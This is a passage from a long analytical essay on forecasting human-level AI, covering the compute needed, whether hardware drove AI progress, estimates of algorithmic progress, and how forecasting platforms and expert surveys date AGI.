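Some of Alexander's critics think he judged Cotra too leniently. They argue that anyone can extend a trend in computing, but that estimating how much computing human-level AI needs is harder, and a mistake there matters more. Yudkowsky had made a broader version of this argument in 2021.

Alexander replied that an error in the estimate of how much computing is needed matters less than an error in the estimate of how fast computing grows, because the forecast spans about twelve powers of ten and a wrong growth rate compounds every year. He also found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. The result barely changes if he keeps only the anchor he considers most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days.

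The arithmetic partly supports him. At the measured growth rate, moving from the short-horizon anchor to the medium one multiplies the requirement by 300 but delays the date by only three years. Across all the anchors, though, the dates run from 2024 to 2037, which is a wide spread for judging whether 2030 is right. The cancelling is less reassuring, because a guess that is much too high and another that is much too low can average out to a sensible number even if we learn nothing about AI from either.

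One of the inputs behind the anchors looks especially weak. Cotra assumed that machine learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, drawing on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Alexander highlighted this point, made by the commenter David Schneider-Joseph, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed it.

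The forecast cited in the report card is the best evidence that the computing requirement is not a minor matter, because correcting it moved the date more than correcting the growth rate did. Alexander writes that putting the new growth figures into Davidson's model moves its forecast to 2030, but Crox also changed the requirement. Faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Cutting the computing required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, using the methods of 2022 as the standard, moved it to 2032 on its own. The two changes together gave late 2028 in Crox's central case and 2030 when he averaged over a range of cases.

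Crox based his new requirement on what AI could already do rather than on biology. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and that they represented about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation would take a millionfold increase, so Crox could calculate how much remained. The 2.5% is a rough judgement from a plausible range of 1% to 10%, and the millionfold increase is assumed, but current AI is still a better starting point than a worm's nervous system. If the model now gives a believable date, the biological anchors are not much of the reason.

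Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* also estimates the requirement without relying on the brain, but it uses scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a language model's error and its size, data and training compute. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing was almost impossible to tell from a person's over a long passage. Such a model could presumably do the intellectual work behind the writing. The estimate is an upper limit because a model might become transformative well before it could imitate human writing that closely.

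### No estimate has been confirmed

Nobody has confirmed any of these requirements, because that would take a human-level AI whose computing someone had measured. The evidence so far counts against Cotra's lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor. If methods improved threefold a year between 2020 and 2025, Grok 4's training compute was worth about 10^29 FLOP by the standards of her report. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, yet a second Industrial Revolution had not begun. Her other medians are at least a thousand times higher than Grok 4's adjusted total, so no model released by then could have tested them.

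Alexander thinks the length of the tasks that AI can complete gives some evidence about the horizon. According to the research group METR, by early 2026 AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching those that take a day. He ruled out the shortest horizon because AI systems could do short tasks without being human-level. He also cited a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously improve itself.

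His argument mixes two different measures. METR records how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. Developers train language models largely by having them predict the next word, and they can check each prediction immediately. If such a model can then do work that takes a person hours, short-horizon training has carried over to longer tasks, and the computing needed could be nearer the low end of her range. But developers now also train models on longer tasks, so it is hard to say how much of the ability came from short-horizon training.

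The older estimates of the brain's speed are even harder to test. Machines far faster than 10^14 operations per second have existed for years without producing human-level AI, but Moravec and Carlsmith could both answer that the right software was missing. A human-level AI that ran on 10^15 FLOP/s would prove Carlsmith right that this is enough. He could still be right if developers never built one, because no one can test every possible program.

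## Whether computing power caused the progress

Moravec's 1998 paper starts from the causal claim that AI machines improve at the same pace as their makers get faster hardware. If he was right, anyone who can forecast the price of computing can forecast AI.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that AI progressed slowly while its programs had little computing power and faster once they had more. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 million instructions per second (MIPS), because budgets shrank and some researchers believed that the early machines ought to have been fast enough. From 1990 the speed available to each program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. In those years programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country.

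He also matched what programs could do to the speed of the computers they ran on. At 1 MIPS, a vision program could follow a white line. At 10 MIPS it could track a patch of grey in a moving picture, at 100 it could follow a road, and at 1,000 it could build a rough three-dimensional map of its surroundings. In the late 1980s, programs for reading print ran on 10-MIPS computers and relied on letter-shape detectors that programmers had built by hand. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, these programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

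The reading programs are the best part of this evidence because they suggest how faster hardware could lead to better methods. Learning takes more computing than following hand-written rules, so programmers had little use for it on slow machines. The rest of the evidence is a correlation, and other things changed in the 1990s too. Sphinx II, a speech program from 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers, and a faster computer would have been little help without those recordings.

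### McCarthy's billionfold objection

McCarthy doubted the claim when Moravec first made it. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence "with even a billion times the present processing power", a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He believed existing computers were fast enough, but accepted that the shortest path to human-level intelligence might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

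McCarthy also proposed a test, reasoning that if computers lacked only speed, a slow one could do the same work given more time. On Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could do everything human vision does to one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and the laboratory's newer KL-10 could do it in about nine. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy thought Moravec should be able to demonstrate brute-force vision on a single picture.

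This was a fair challenge to Moravec's statement, which McCarthy called "simply false", that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed. But waiting longer can make up for a slow computer only if the researcher already knows what program to run. At nine hours an image, a researcher looking for the right program could make about a thousand attempts a year. Training is also trial and error, on a much larger scale. Training AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, required about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which would have taken a PDP-10 about 15,000 years.

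McCarthy's other point, that the ideas of 1976 might have failed on computers of any speed, is harder to answer. Later critics of hardware extrapolation have also relied on it.

### Whose computer matters?

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked how computing power was supposed to cause progress in AI. He pointed out that if progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the largest machine any AI researcher can use, then Moravec's record of typical machines is the wrong evidence.

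Moravec answered that AI had never had the money for a real supercomputer, and that the cheaper substitutes worked badly. During a sabbatical in 1992 he had tried to run his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, and the computer on his desk already ran at 20.

He then sketched a model in which a funder supports a thousand researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer. Each researcher costs $100,000 a year, and each computer costs the same. He assumed that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS and that the price of computing halves every year. The funder can keep everyone or spend the same money on fewer people with faster computers.

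| Researchers | Computing for each | Year the hardware is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 |
| 500 | 2× | 19 |
| 125 | 8× | 17 |
| 10 | 100× | 14 |

Moravec did not believe that ten people could do it by year 14, because they could not make enough attempts and many discoveries depend on luck. So progress in his model depends on researchers as well as hardware, and he conceded that other shortages would appear if someone suddenly gave a few researchers enormous machines. He still held that under the conditions of 1998 computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

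Hanson replied that a complete model would need a production function, a formula for how the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and the speed of their computers. Without one, the model could justify absurd plans. For example, if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best policy would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

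In the deep-learning era, the answer to Hanson's first question has mostly been the largest machine. The language models that changed opinion about AI came from a few companies with far more computing power than the typical researcher. Moravec partly expected this. He wrote that Microsoft or another company might greatly increase its researchers' computing power, which would speed up their work, though not proportionally.

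Hanson's second objection was that Moravec's evidence came from only some fields of AI. Progress in chess, speech and handwriting had tracked the speed of computers, but many AI researchers avoided those fields because they thought speed limited progress there. They chose problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and Moravec had no evidence that faster computers would help with those. GPT-3 later provided some evidence by picking up a great deal of knowledge from predicting internet text, without anyone typing in facts. Knowledge did turn out to be a limit, but once developers had enough text, they could overcome much of that limit with computing.

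### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave the link between computing and performance a mathematical form. They trained language models of many sizes and found a scaling law: the error fell along a smooth curve as training compute rose. Gwern used this version for GPT-3:

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days give a loss of 1.73, which means the model assigns the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 18%. A thousand times as much compute would lower the loss to 1.24 and raise that probability to about 29%.

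Because the exponent is so small, multiplying the computing by ten cuts the loss by only about 10%, and halving the loss takes nearly two million times as much computing. Steady improvement therefore requires exponential growth in computing, which Moravec and Kurzweil expected.

The general pattern has lasted better than the details. GPT-3 fell on the curve even though it used several powers of ten more computing than the models Kaplan's group had studied. But in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the group had recommended too little data for large models. They used a formula that treats the size of the model and the amount of data separately:

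loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing has to choose between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann's group recommended increasing both in equal proportion, so a developer with a hundred times the computing would use ten times the parameters and ten times the data. As Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues explain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), later researchers traced Kaplan's error to the small size of his models, the parameters he left out of the count and a detail of his training schedule.

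Researchers can use a scaling law to forecast how well a model will predict text, but not what the model will be able to do. Gwern knew of nobody who had quantitatively predicted that GPT-3's abilities would appear at the scale they did, or who could say which abilities would come with the next drop in prediction error.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a broader conclusion from AI's history. As Albanie summarises it, methods that exploit growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. Albanie himself spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for computer vision, but in early 2021 a simple system beat them because its makers had trained it with far more computing power. He now calls his view the "Compute Theory of Everything".

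Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have found a network design that keeps improving with size, they can simply train larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Gwern contrasted this with DeepMind's approach in 2020, which treated computing as a tool for finding the right algorithms one by one. Gwern had been highly sceptical of the hypothesis in 2004, but by 2020 thought its supporters had been right: "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come".

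Both arguments include a condition that Moravec's claim leaves out. Sutton recommended only methods that can use more computing, and Gwern's hypothesis applies only after someone has found a design that scales. The arguments explain why computing matters so much after such a discovery, but a forecaster can't use them to predict when it will come.

### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky built his case against hardware extrapolation on this gap. In symbols, his three factors imply that human-level AI arrives in the first year t when:

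C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

The computing that a mind requires depends on what people know about building minds. Yudkowsky compared plotting only the available computing to relying on his joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would be destroyed without knowing today's minimum.

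He was confident that R could fall below the computing a brain uses. Neurons are slow, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once, and a fast machine that works in sequence can imitate a slow parallel one more easily than the reverse. He also estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. These are good reasons to doubt that the brain sets a minimum, but they don't show whether hardware or knowledge was holding AI back.

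Carl Shulman replied in the comments that a forecaster should use all the inputs but give computing the most weight because it had changed the most. Computing had grown by many powers of ten, while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few. More computing also helps indirectly, because researchers can run more experiments and study methods that were previously too slow to be worth the effort.

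Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that slow growth in labour does not mean slow growth in knowledge, because even a constant number of researchers can keep accumulating discoveries. She asked whether any reasonable amount of extra computing would let ELIZA-style chatbots, which follow hand-written rules, compete with GPT-3, or let the search method of older game programs match AlphaGo.

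Another commenter suggested that every algorithm has a range within which more computing helps, that returns diminish steeply above it, and that new algorithms mainly extend the range. On this view, most progress came from computing, even though better algorithms made it usable. Kosoy doubted that performance would follow one smooth curve across such different algorithms. The commenter's conclusion also depends on how one assigns credit. When a new method lets developers use a thousand times more computing, one could credit the result to the computing, as the commenter did, or to the method.

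### Chess in 1995 and 2015

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano used measurements of chess programs to compare Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. He avoided the newest programs, which use neural networks, because they need a lot of computing during development as well as during play.

With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship using about one-fiftieth of the computing that the winner, Fritz, used. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have won for far less than a thousandth of what Fritz's team spent on computing. On a logarithmic scale, hardware therefore accounts for at least 64% of the progress and software for the rest.

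Software looks far more important if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015, because the old programs basically could not reach that level however much computing they had. Both comparisons use the same programs, but the first is about doing an old task with fewer resources, and the second is about becoming able to do a new one. Human-level AI would be a new ability, so the second comparison, which is less favorable to hardware, is closer to the question about Moravec.

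### How fast methods have improved

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of computing power and better methods in deep learning as well. They measure algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers get the same result with less computing. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halves every nine months, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months.

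In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues estimated that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the computing used grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, computing accounts for 62% of the combined gain and better methods for 38%. They concluded that better methods had mattered less than growth in computing.

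Later estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling cost of running openly available models and removes the part due to cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of ability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, tracks the least training compute that has reached a given score. Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is at the low end and is based on speed records for training a small language model. Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and gave his own best guess.

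| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, speed records | Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Initial training on text | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running models | about 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly initial training | 6-fold (2 to 50) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
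| MIRI | Catching up with existing abilities | 16-fold to 60-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Catching up is easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one. Researchers usually count only the small model's training compute, so they attribute the saving to better methods even though the large model also took compute to train. Statistical problems add to the uncertainty. Ho acknowledged that his 2024 study had treated all laboratories as equally skilled at any one time, and that correcting this might reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of the original figure.

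*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares models instead of measuring a trend. Among the most capable models, training compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance. Across all models, differences between companies explain 14–18% of them. These results favour Moravec, but in this kind of analysis, gains from a method that works well only in large models can look like gains from computing power.

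### Better data as a rival explanation

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better training data. Beren argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They trained small models with every combination of public methods and public text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold.

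*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists data beside computing and algorithms as a driver of progress, but neither Moravec's claim nor Yudkowsky's three factors treat data as a separate factor. Data is partly a product of computing, since developers use trained programs to filter text and to write more of it. But Moravec could not have predicted from his price curve how much text people would put on the internet.

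The experiment stopped at 10^19 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, and careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text. Patel and Han also warned against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. They thought its main benefit was making larger amounts of computing usable at all, because training runs tend to break down as models and computer clusters grow.

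### Gains that appear only at scale

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines the causes in the usual way, multiplying the gains from better hardware, higher investment and more efficient algorithms to get effective compute. This calculation assumes that a more efficient algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence against that assumption. They trained small language models, removed the improvements of the past decade one at a time, and measured how much more computing the models then needed. Most improvements had cut the computing needed by less than half. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in Ho's study.

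They then compared two network designs at several sizes. One was the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token after another. The other was the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which GPT-3 uses. Suppose that the avoidable part of the LSTM's error falls as C^−a and the Transformer's falls faster, as C^−b. The Transformer's saving is then:

saving = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

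The saving grows with the amount of computing because b is larger than a. The LSTM needed 29 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach the lowest error compared, but eight times as much to reach a higher error. Extrapolating the curves to the training runs of 2023 gave a 352-fold saving. Switching from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's gave another 3.7-fold saving, and all other changes gave 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, the savings come to about 3,360-fold. The switches to the Transformer and to Hoffmann's recipe account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

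If Ho's figure for the growth of computing is right, these results instead imply that computing alone accounts for about 66% of the progress from 2012 to 2023, the two changes whose value depends on scale account for 30%, and all other improvements account for 4%.

The weak point is the extrapolation from experiments that, Ho noted, used at most 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, to conclusions about models trained with as much as 10^23. A small error in either scaling exponent would change the result a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data and left out the later stages of training. Still, other evidence is consistent with their conclusions. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that some methods that help large models do nothing for small ones, or make them worse.

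Scale-dependence also makes the speed of algorithmic progress depend on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains ever larger Transformers of the latest type without inventing anything new. The efficiency of its methods seems to grow by 63% a year compared with the LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers may have mistaken the growing benefit of one old invention for a steady supply of new ones. In that case, some of the software progress they recorded was an effect of more computing.

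### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

From late 2024, much of the improvement came from a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes eighteen months of OpenAI's gains to this later training alone, applied to the same underlying model, GPT-4o. Meanwhile, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that headlines in autumn 2024 declared scaling dead and that many people found OpenAI's large GPT-4.5 disappointing when it appeared in February 2025.

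Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. The models also cost much more to run, so part of that gain came from using more compute at runtime rather than in training.

Reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for its o3 model as for o1. They spent over 400,000 hours of processor time looking for a scaling law, and found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

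R = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the computing used, and M is the amount of computing that gives half of the possible gain. B sets the steepness. If B is 1, three times M gives 75% of the gain and nine times M gives 90%, after which extra computing adds very little.

The ceiling depends on the method. When Khatri and colleagues did the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision, the ceiling, A, rose from 0.52 to 0.61. No amount of extra training with the old arithmetic would have reached the new level, which is a small example of Kosoy's objection. But larger models also had higher ceilings, and they take more computing to create. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so researchers may need a lot of computing to find out which method is best.

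These curves are less useful to a forecaster than the older scaling laws. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that projections in mathematics are reliable for up to about twice the computing power, and that projections in coding and planning vary more, whereas Kaplan's curve had held over several powers of ten.

The timing of reinforcement learning's success supports Moravec more than the ceilings do. Beren points out that it began to work on language models once they were good enough to solve some problems by chance, because a model that never succeeds leaves training nothing to strengthen. Ho similarly thinks that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. So a method that looks like a new idea may have needed better hardware before it could work. But Ho also observed in 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in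 training compute, and he thought better data was the best explanation.

### What "caused" can mean

Better methods and more computing power multiplied each other's effects, so the credit can't be divided between them, just as nobody can say how much of a field's area is due to its length. But the figures of Gundlach and colleagues can be used to estimate the gain if one of them had stayed the same. Better methods without larger training runs would have brought a gain of less than a hundredfold. More computing power with the methods of 2012 would have brought a ten-million-fold gain, provided that LSTMs kept improving at sizes nobody has tried. Together they brought a gain of about 34 billion-fold. Progress would have been much slower without either one, but holding back computing would have slowed it more, because it would also have removed most of the benefit of the Transformer.

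*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers something close to the production function that Hanson asked for in 1998. In its model, researchers and existing AI systems produce better algorithms, and algorithms and training compute together produce more capable AI. The paper measures each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when one input rises by 1%. It adds that algorithmic progress has depended on continued growth in computing. A laboratory can use elasticities to decide whether to spend its next dollar on chips or researchers, but they measure the effects of small changes in an input, which are little help in estimating what would have happened without it.

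A forecaster needs to know which cause set the timing. Gwern thinks older network designs would probably have worked in place of the Transformer, given more computing and data. If the 352-fold saving is right, cheaper chips alone, providing 35% more computing per dollar each year, would have taken almost twenty years to make up for its absence. Developers who increased their training compute fivefold a year could have done it in under four. An invention therefore affects a forecast based only on chip prices much more than one that also accounts for rapidly rising spending.

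Moravec's statement that computing was the pacing factor has held up well, in that learning methods became useful as computers became fast enough for them, and the largest gains from better designs appeared only in large training runs. His stronger claim, that AI improves at the same pace as hardware, is wrong for the deep-learning era. Falling chip prices contributed to the progress, but other causes grew faster. Ho's best estimate of the gain from better methods and data is tenfold a year, many times the rate at which chips became cheaper, and most of the growth in training compute came from larger budgets.

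## Whether the forecast dates are holding

Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check whether Kurzweil's date of 2029 or Moravec's of about 2040 is right. People who call the two forecasters vindicated rely partly on current forecasts, especially the claim that forecasting platforms have converged near 2029. These platforms pool many people's probabilities or bets on questions with written rules for settling them. The claim is roughly right for questions about the Turing test, but forecasts of broader abilities run from 2027 to 2036.

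### What the platforms forecast

Metaculus, which scores its users on accuracy, runs two widely quoted questions about AI. According to Longterm Wiki, its "general AI" question settles when a single system can pass a hard Turing test, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari or something equivalent, average 90% on an exam covering many academic subjects with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, specifies a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send pictures and audio as well as text.

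The "weakly general" question has easier conditions and does not require a robot. One system must hold a convincing text conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the game and the rule that a single system must meet every condition. The question could therefore stay open just because no developer chooses to train its best model on an old video game.

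Around July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. Its users gave general AI a one-in-four chance of arriving by March 2028 and the same chance of arriving after October 2036. In September 2025, the page for Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) showed a median of April 2029 for a long Turing test with well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. This is the date closest to Kurzweil's, though the question is narrower.

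Manifold's users, who bet with play money, gave an expected year of 2036 on their copy of the general AI question in spring 2026. That figure is an average, so a small chance of a very late date pulls it above the median. But The Information reported in late 2025 that Manifold's traders also thought AGI equally likely to come before or after 2036, so averaging is at most only part of the reason the expected year is that late.

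In the bet that The Information described, traders on the real-money markets Kalshi and Polymarket saw an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce in 2026 that it had developed AGI. The bet does not give a date for AGI, but if that chance stayed the same every year, an announcement would become more likely than not between 2030 and the end of 2031. However, a company can announce AGI for commercial reasons, or build it and avoid the word.

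| Platform and question | Forecast | Time of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | September 2027 (median) | about July 2026 |
| Metaculus, long Turing test | April 2029 (median) | September 2025 |
| Metaculus, general AI | November 2030 (median) | about July 2026 |
| Manifold, copy of the general AI question | 2036 (average) | spring 2026 |
| Kalshi and Polymarket, OpenAI announces AGI in 2026 | 11–15% | late 2025 |

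### How the dates have moved since 2020

Both of the main Metaculus forecast dates moved decades earlier. The Decoder reported a forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than users had expected in early 2020. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the 2020 median forecast for general AI at 50 years away.

The dates have moved back and forth since then. The table draws on copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a June 2026 listing from Metaculus, and figures recorded by 80,000 Hours, Manifold and an explainer called *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*

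| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2050 | about 2070 |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2027 | 2033 |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | | 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| About July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Users' forecast for the arrival of general AI was near 2030 in February 2025, moved to 2033 in the winter of 2025–26, and was back near 2030 by July 2026. The date has not settled, since three years is a large swing for an event forecast to be only four to eight years away. Users have become somewhat more certain, however, as the middle half of their forecast narrowed from eleven and a half years in February 2025 to eight and a half in mid-2026.

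### What the surveys found

Surveys of experts give much later dates. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of people who had recently published AI research when machines would be able to do every task better or more cheaply than humans. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

These researchers have a poor record of predicting near-term progress. According to 80,000 Hours, they expected in 2022 that AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Their 2047 forecast is also three years old, and AI has advanced a lot since then.

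*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026 from AI experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The median forecast for AGI's arrival was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

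Those years apply only if most of the panel agrees at some point this century that such a system exists. The median expert thought this 80% likely, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039, so even Moravec's date looks early. Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, expect AGI about ten years before Moravec's date.

The panel also underestimated how fast AI would improve in the next few months. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to finish with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model managed an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This gives some reason to expect the 2050 date to move earlier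 again, though a panel can misjudge software tasks and still be right about how long AI will take to master every profession.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Metaculus's date for general AI and the panel's are about twenty years apart. Differences in wording can easily produce a gap that large. When Grace's team asked about AI that outperforms people at all occupations, instead of all tasks, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. As 80,000 Hours points out, an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year difference mostly reflects how people respond to the question's wording.

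Metaculus's definition is stricter than the Forecasting Research Institute's in requiring a robot that can build the model car, but it is easier to meet in most other ways. A system could satisfy the rest of it by doing well on exams, programming puzzles and conversation, and 80,000 Hours thinks such a system might still be unable to do most remote jobs. The institute's definition requires success in every non-physical occupation, so one occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date by years.

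Another Metaculus forecast gives a rough idea of how much the definition matters. Its users expect that five years after AGI arrives, only about 40% of the US population will have a job, down from around 60% now. Counting from 2030, they therefore expect AI to have taken over a great deal of human work by about 2035, fifteen years before the expert panel's date. On that reading, the definition accounts for about five years of the gap, and real disagreement about AI accounts for the rest. The evidence is weak, because only 28 people answered the employment question, and employment could fall that far while people still outperformed AI in many professions.

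Forecasters can also disagree widely under identical rules. In a 2022 survey, 33 superforecasters used Metaculus's definition and gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2048. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours found that Metaculus users gave the same chance by 2029. Timing explains part of this nineteen-year gap, since the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT appeared. But Manifold's traders, forecasting in 2026 under the same rules, also gave a later date than Metaculus.

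### Why agreement on 2029 is weak support

A forecast of 2029 shouldn't count as a hit for Kurzweil before the year arrives, because forecast dates can pass or slip. When one Manifold market opened, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. The question was still unsettled after that date, and after the January 2026 date that The Decoder had reported. In December 2024 the median was October 2026, and about nineteen months later it had slipped by nearly eleven months. Even a good median is too early about half the time, so these misses don't prove that the forecasters were careless.

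The platforms' forecasts are also weak as independent evidence. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, and such people tend to follow the same news. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how METR's chart of task lengths spread among researchers, engineers and businesspeople. The AI Futures Project, whose own forecasts are widely read, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

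Some of the questions borrow from Kurzweil. The resolution rule for Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* refers traders to a Metaculus question or to the terms of Kurzweil's own bet for a suitable Turing test, and the description quotes Metaculus's forecast. If Manifold, Metaculus and Kurzweil agree about the Turing test, their agreement is therefore not fully independent.

Metaculus forecasters, who are scored on accuracy, cut their dates by decades as language models improved, so the models must have surprised them. That change is still informative, but the real evidence is the models' performance, which anyone can examine directly.

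### What AI can do now

The Remote Labor Index is the measure closest to ordinary paid work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and the index measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the measure, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

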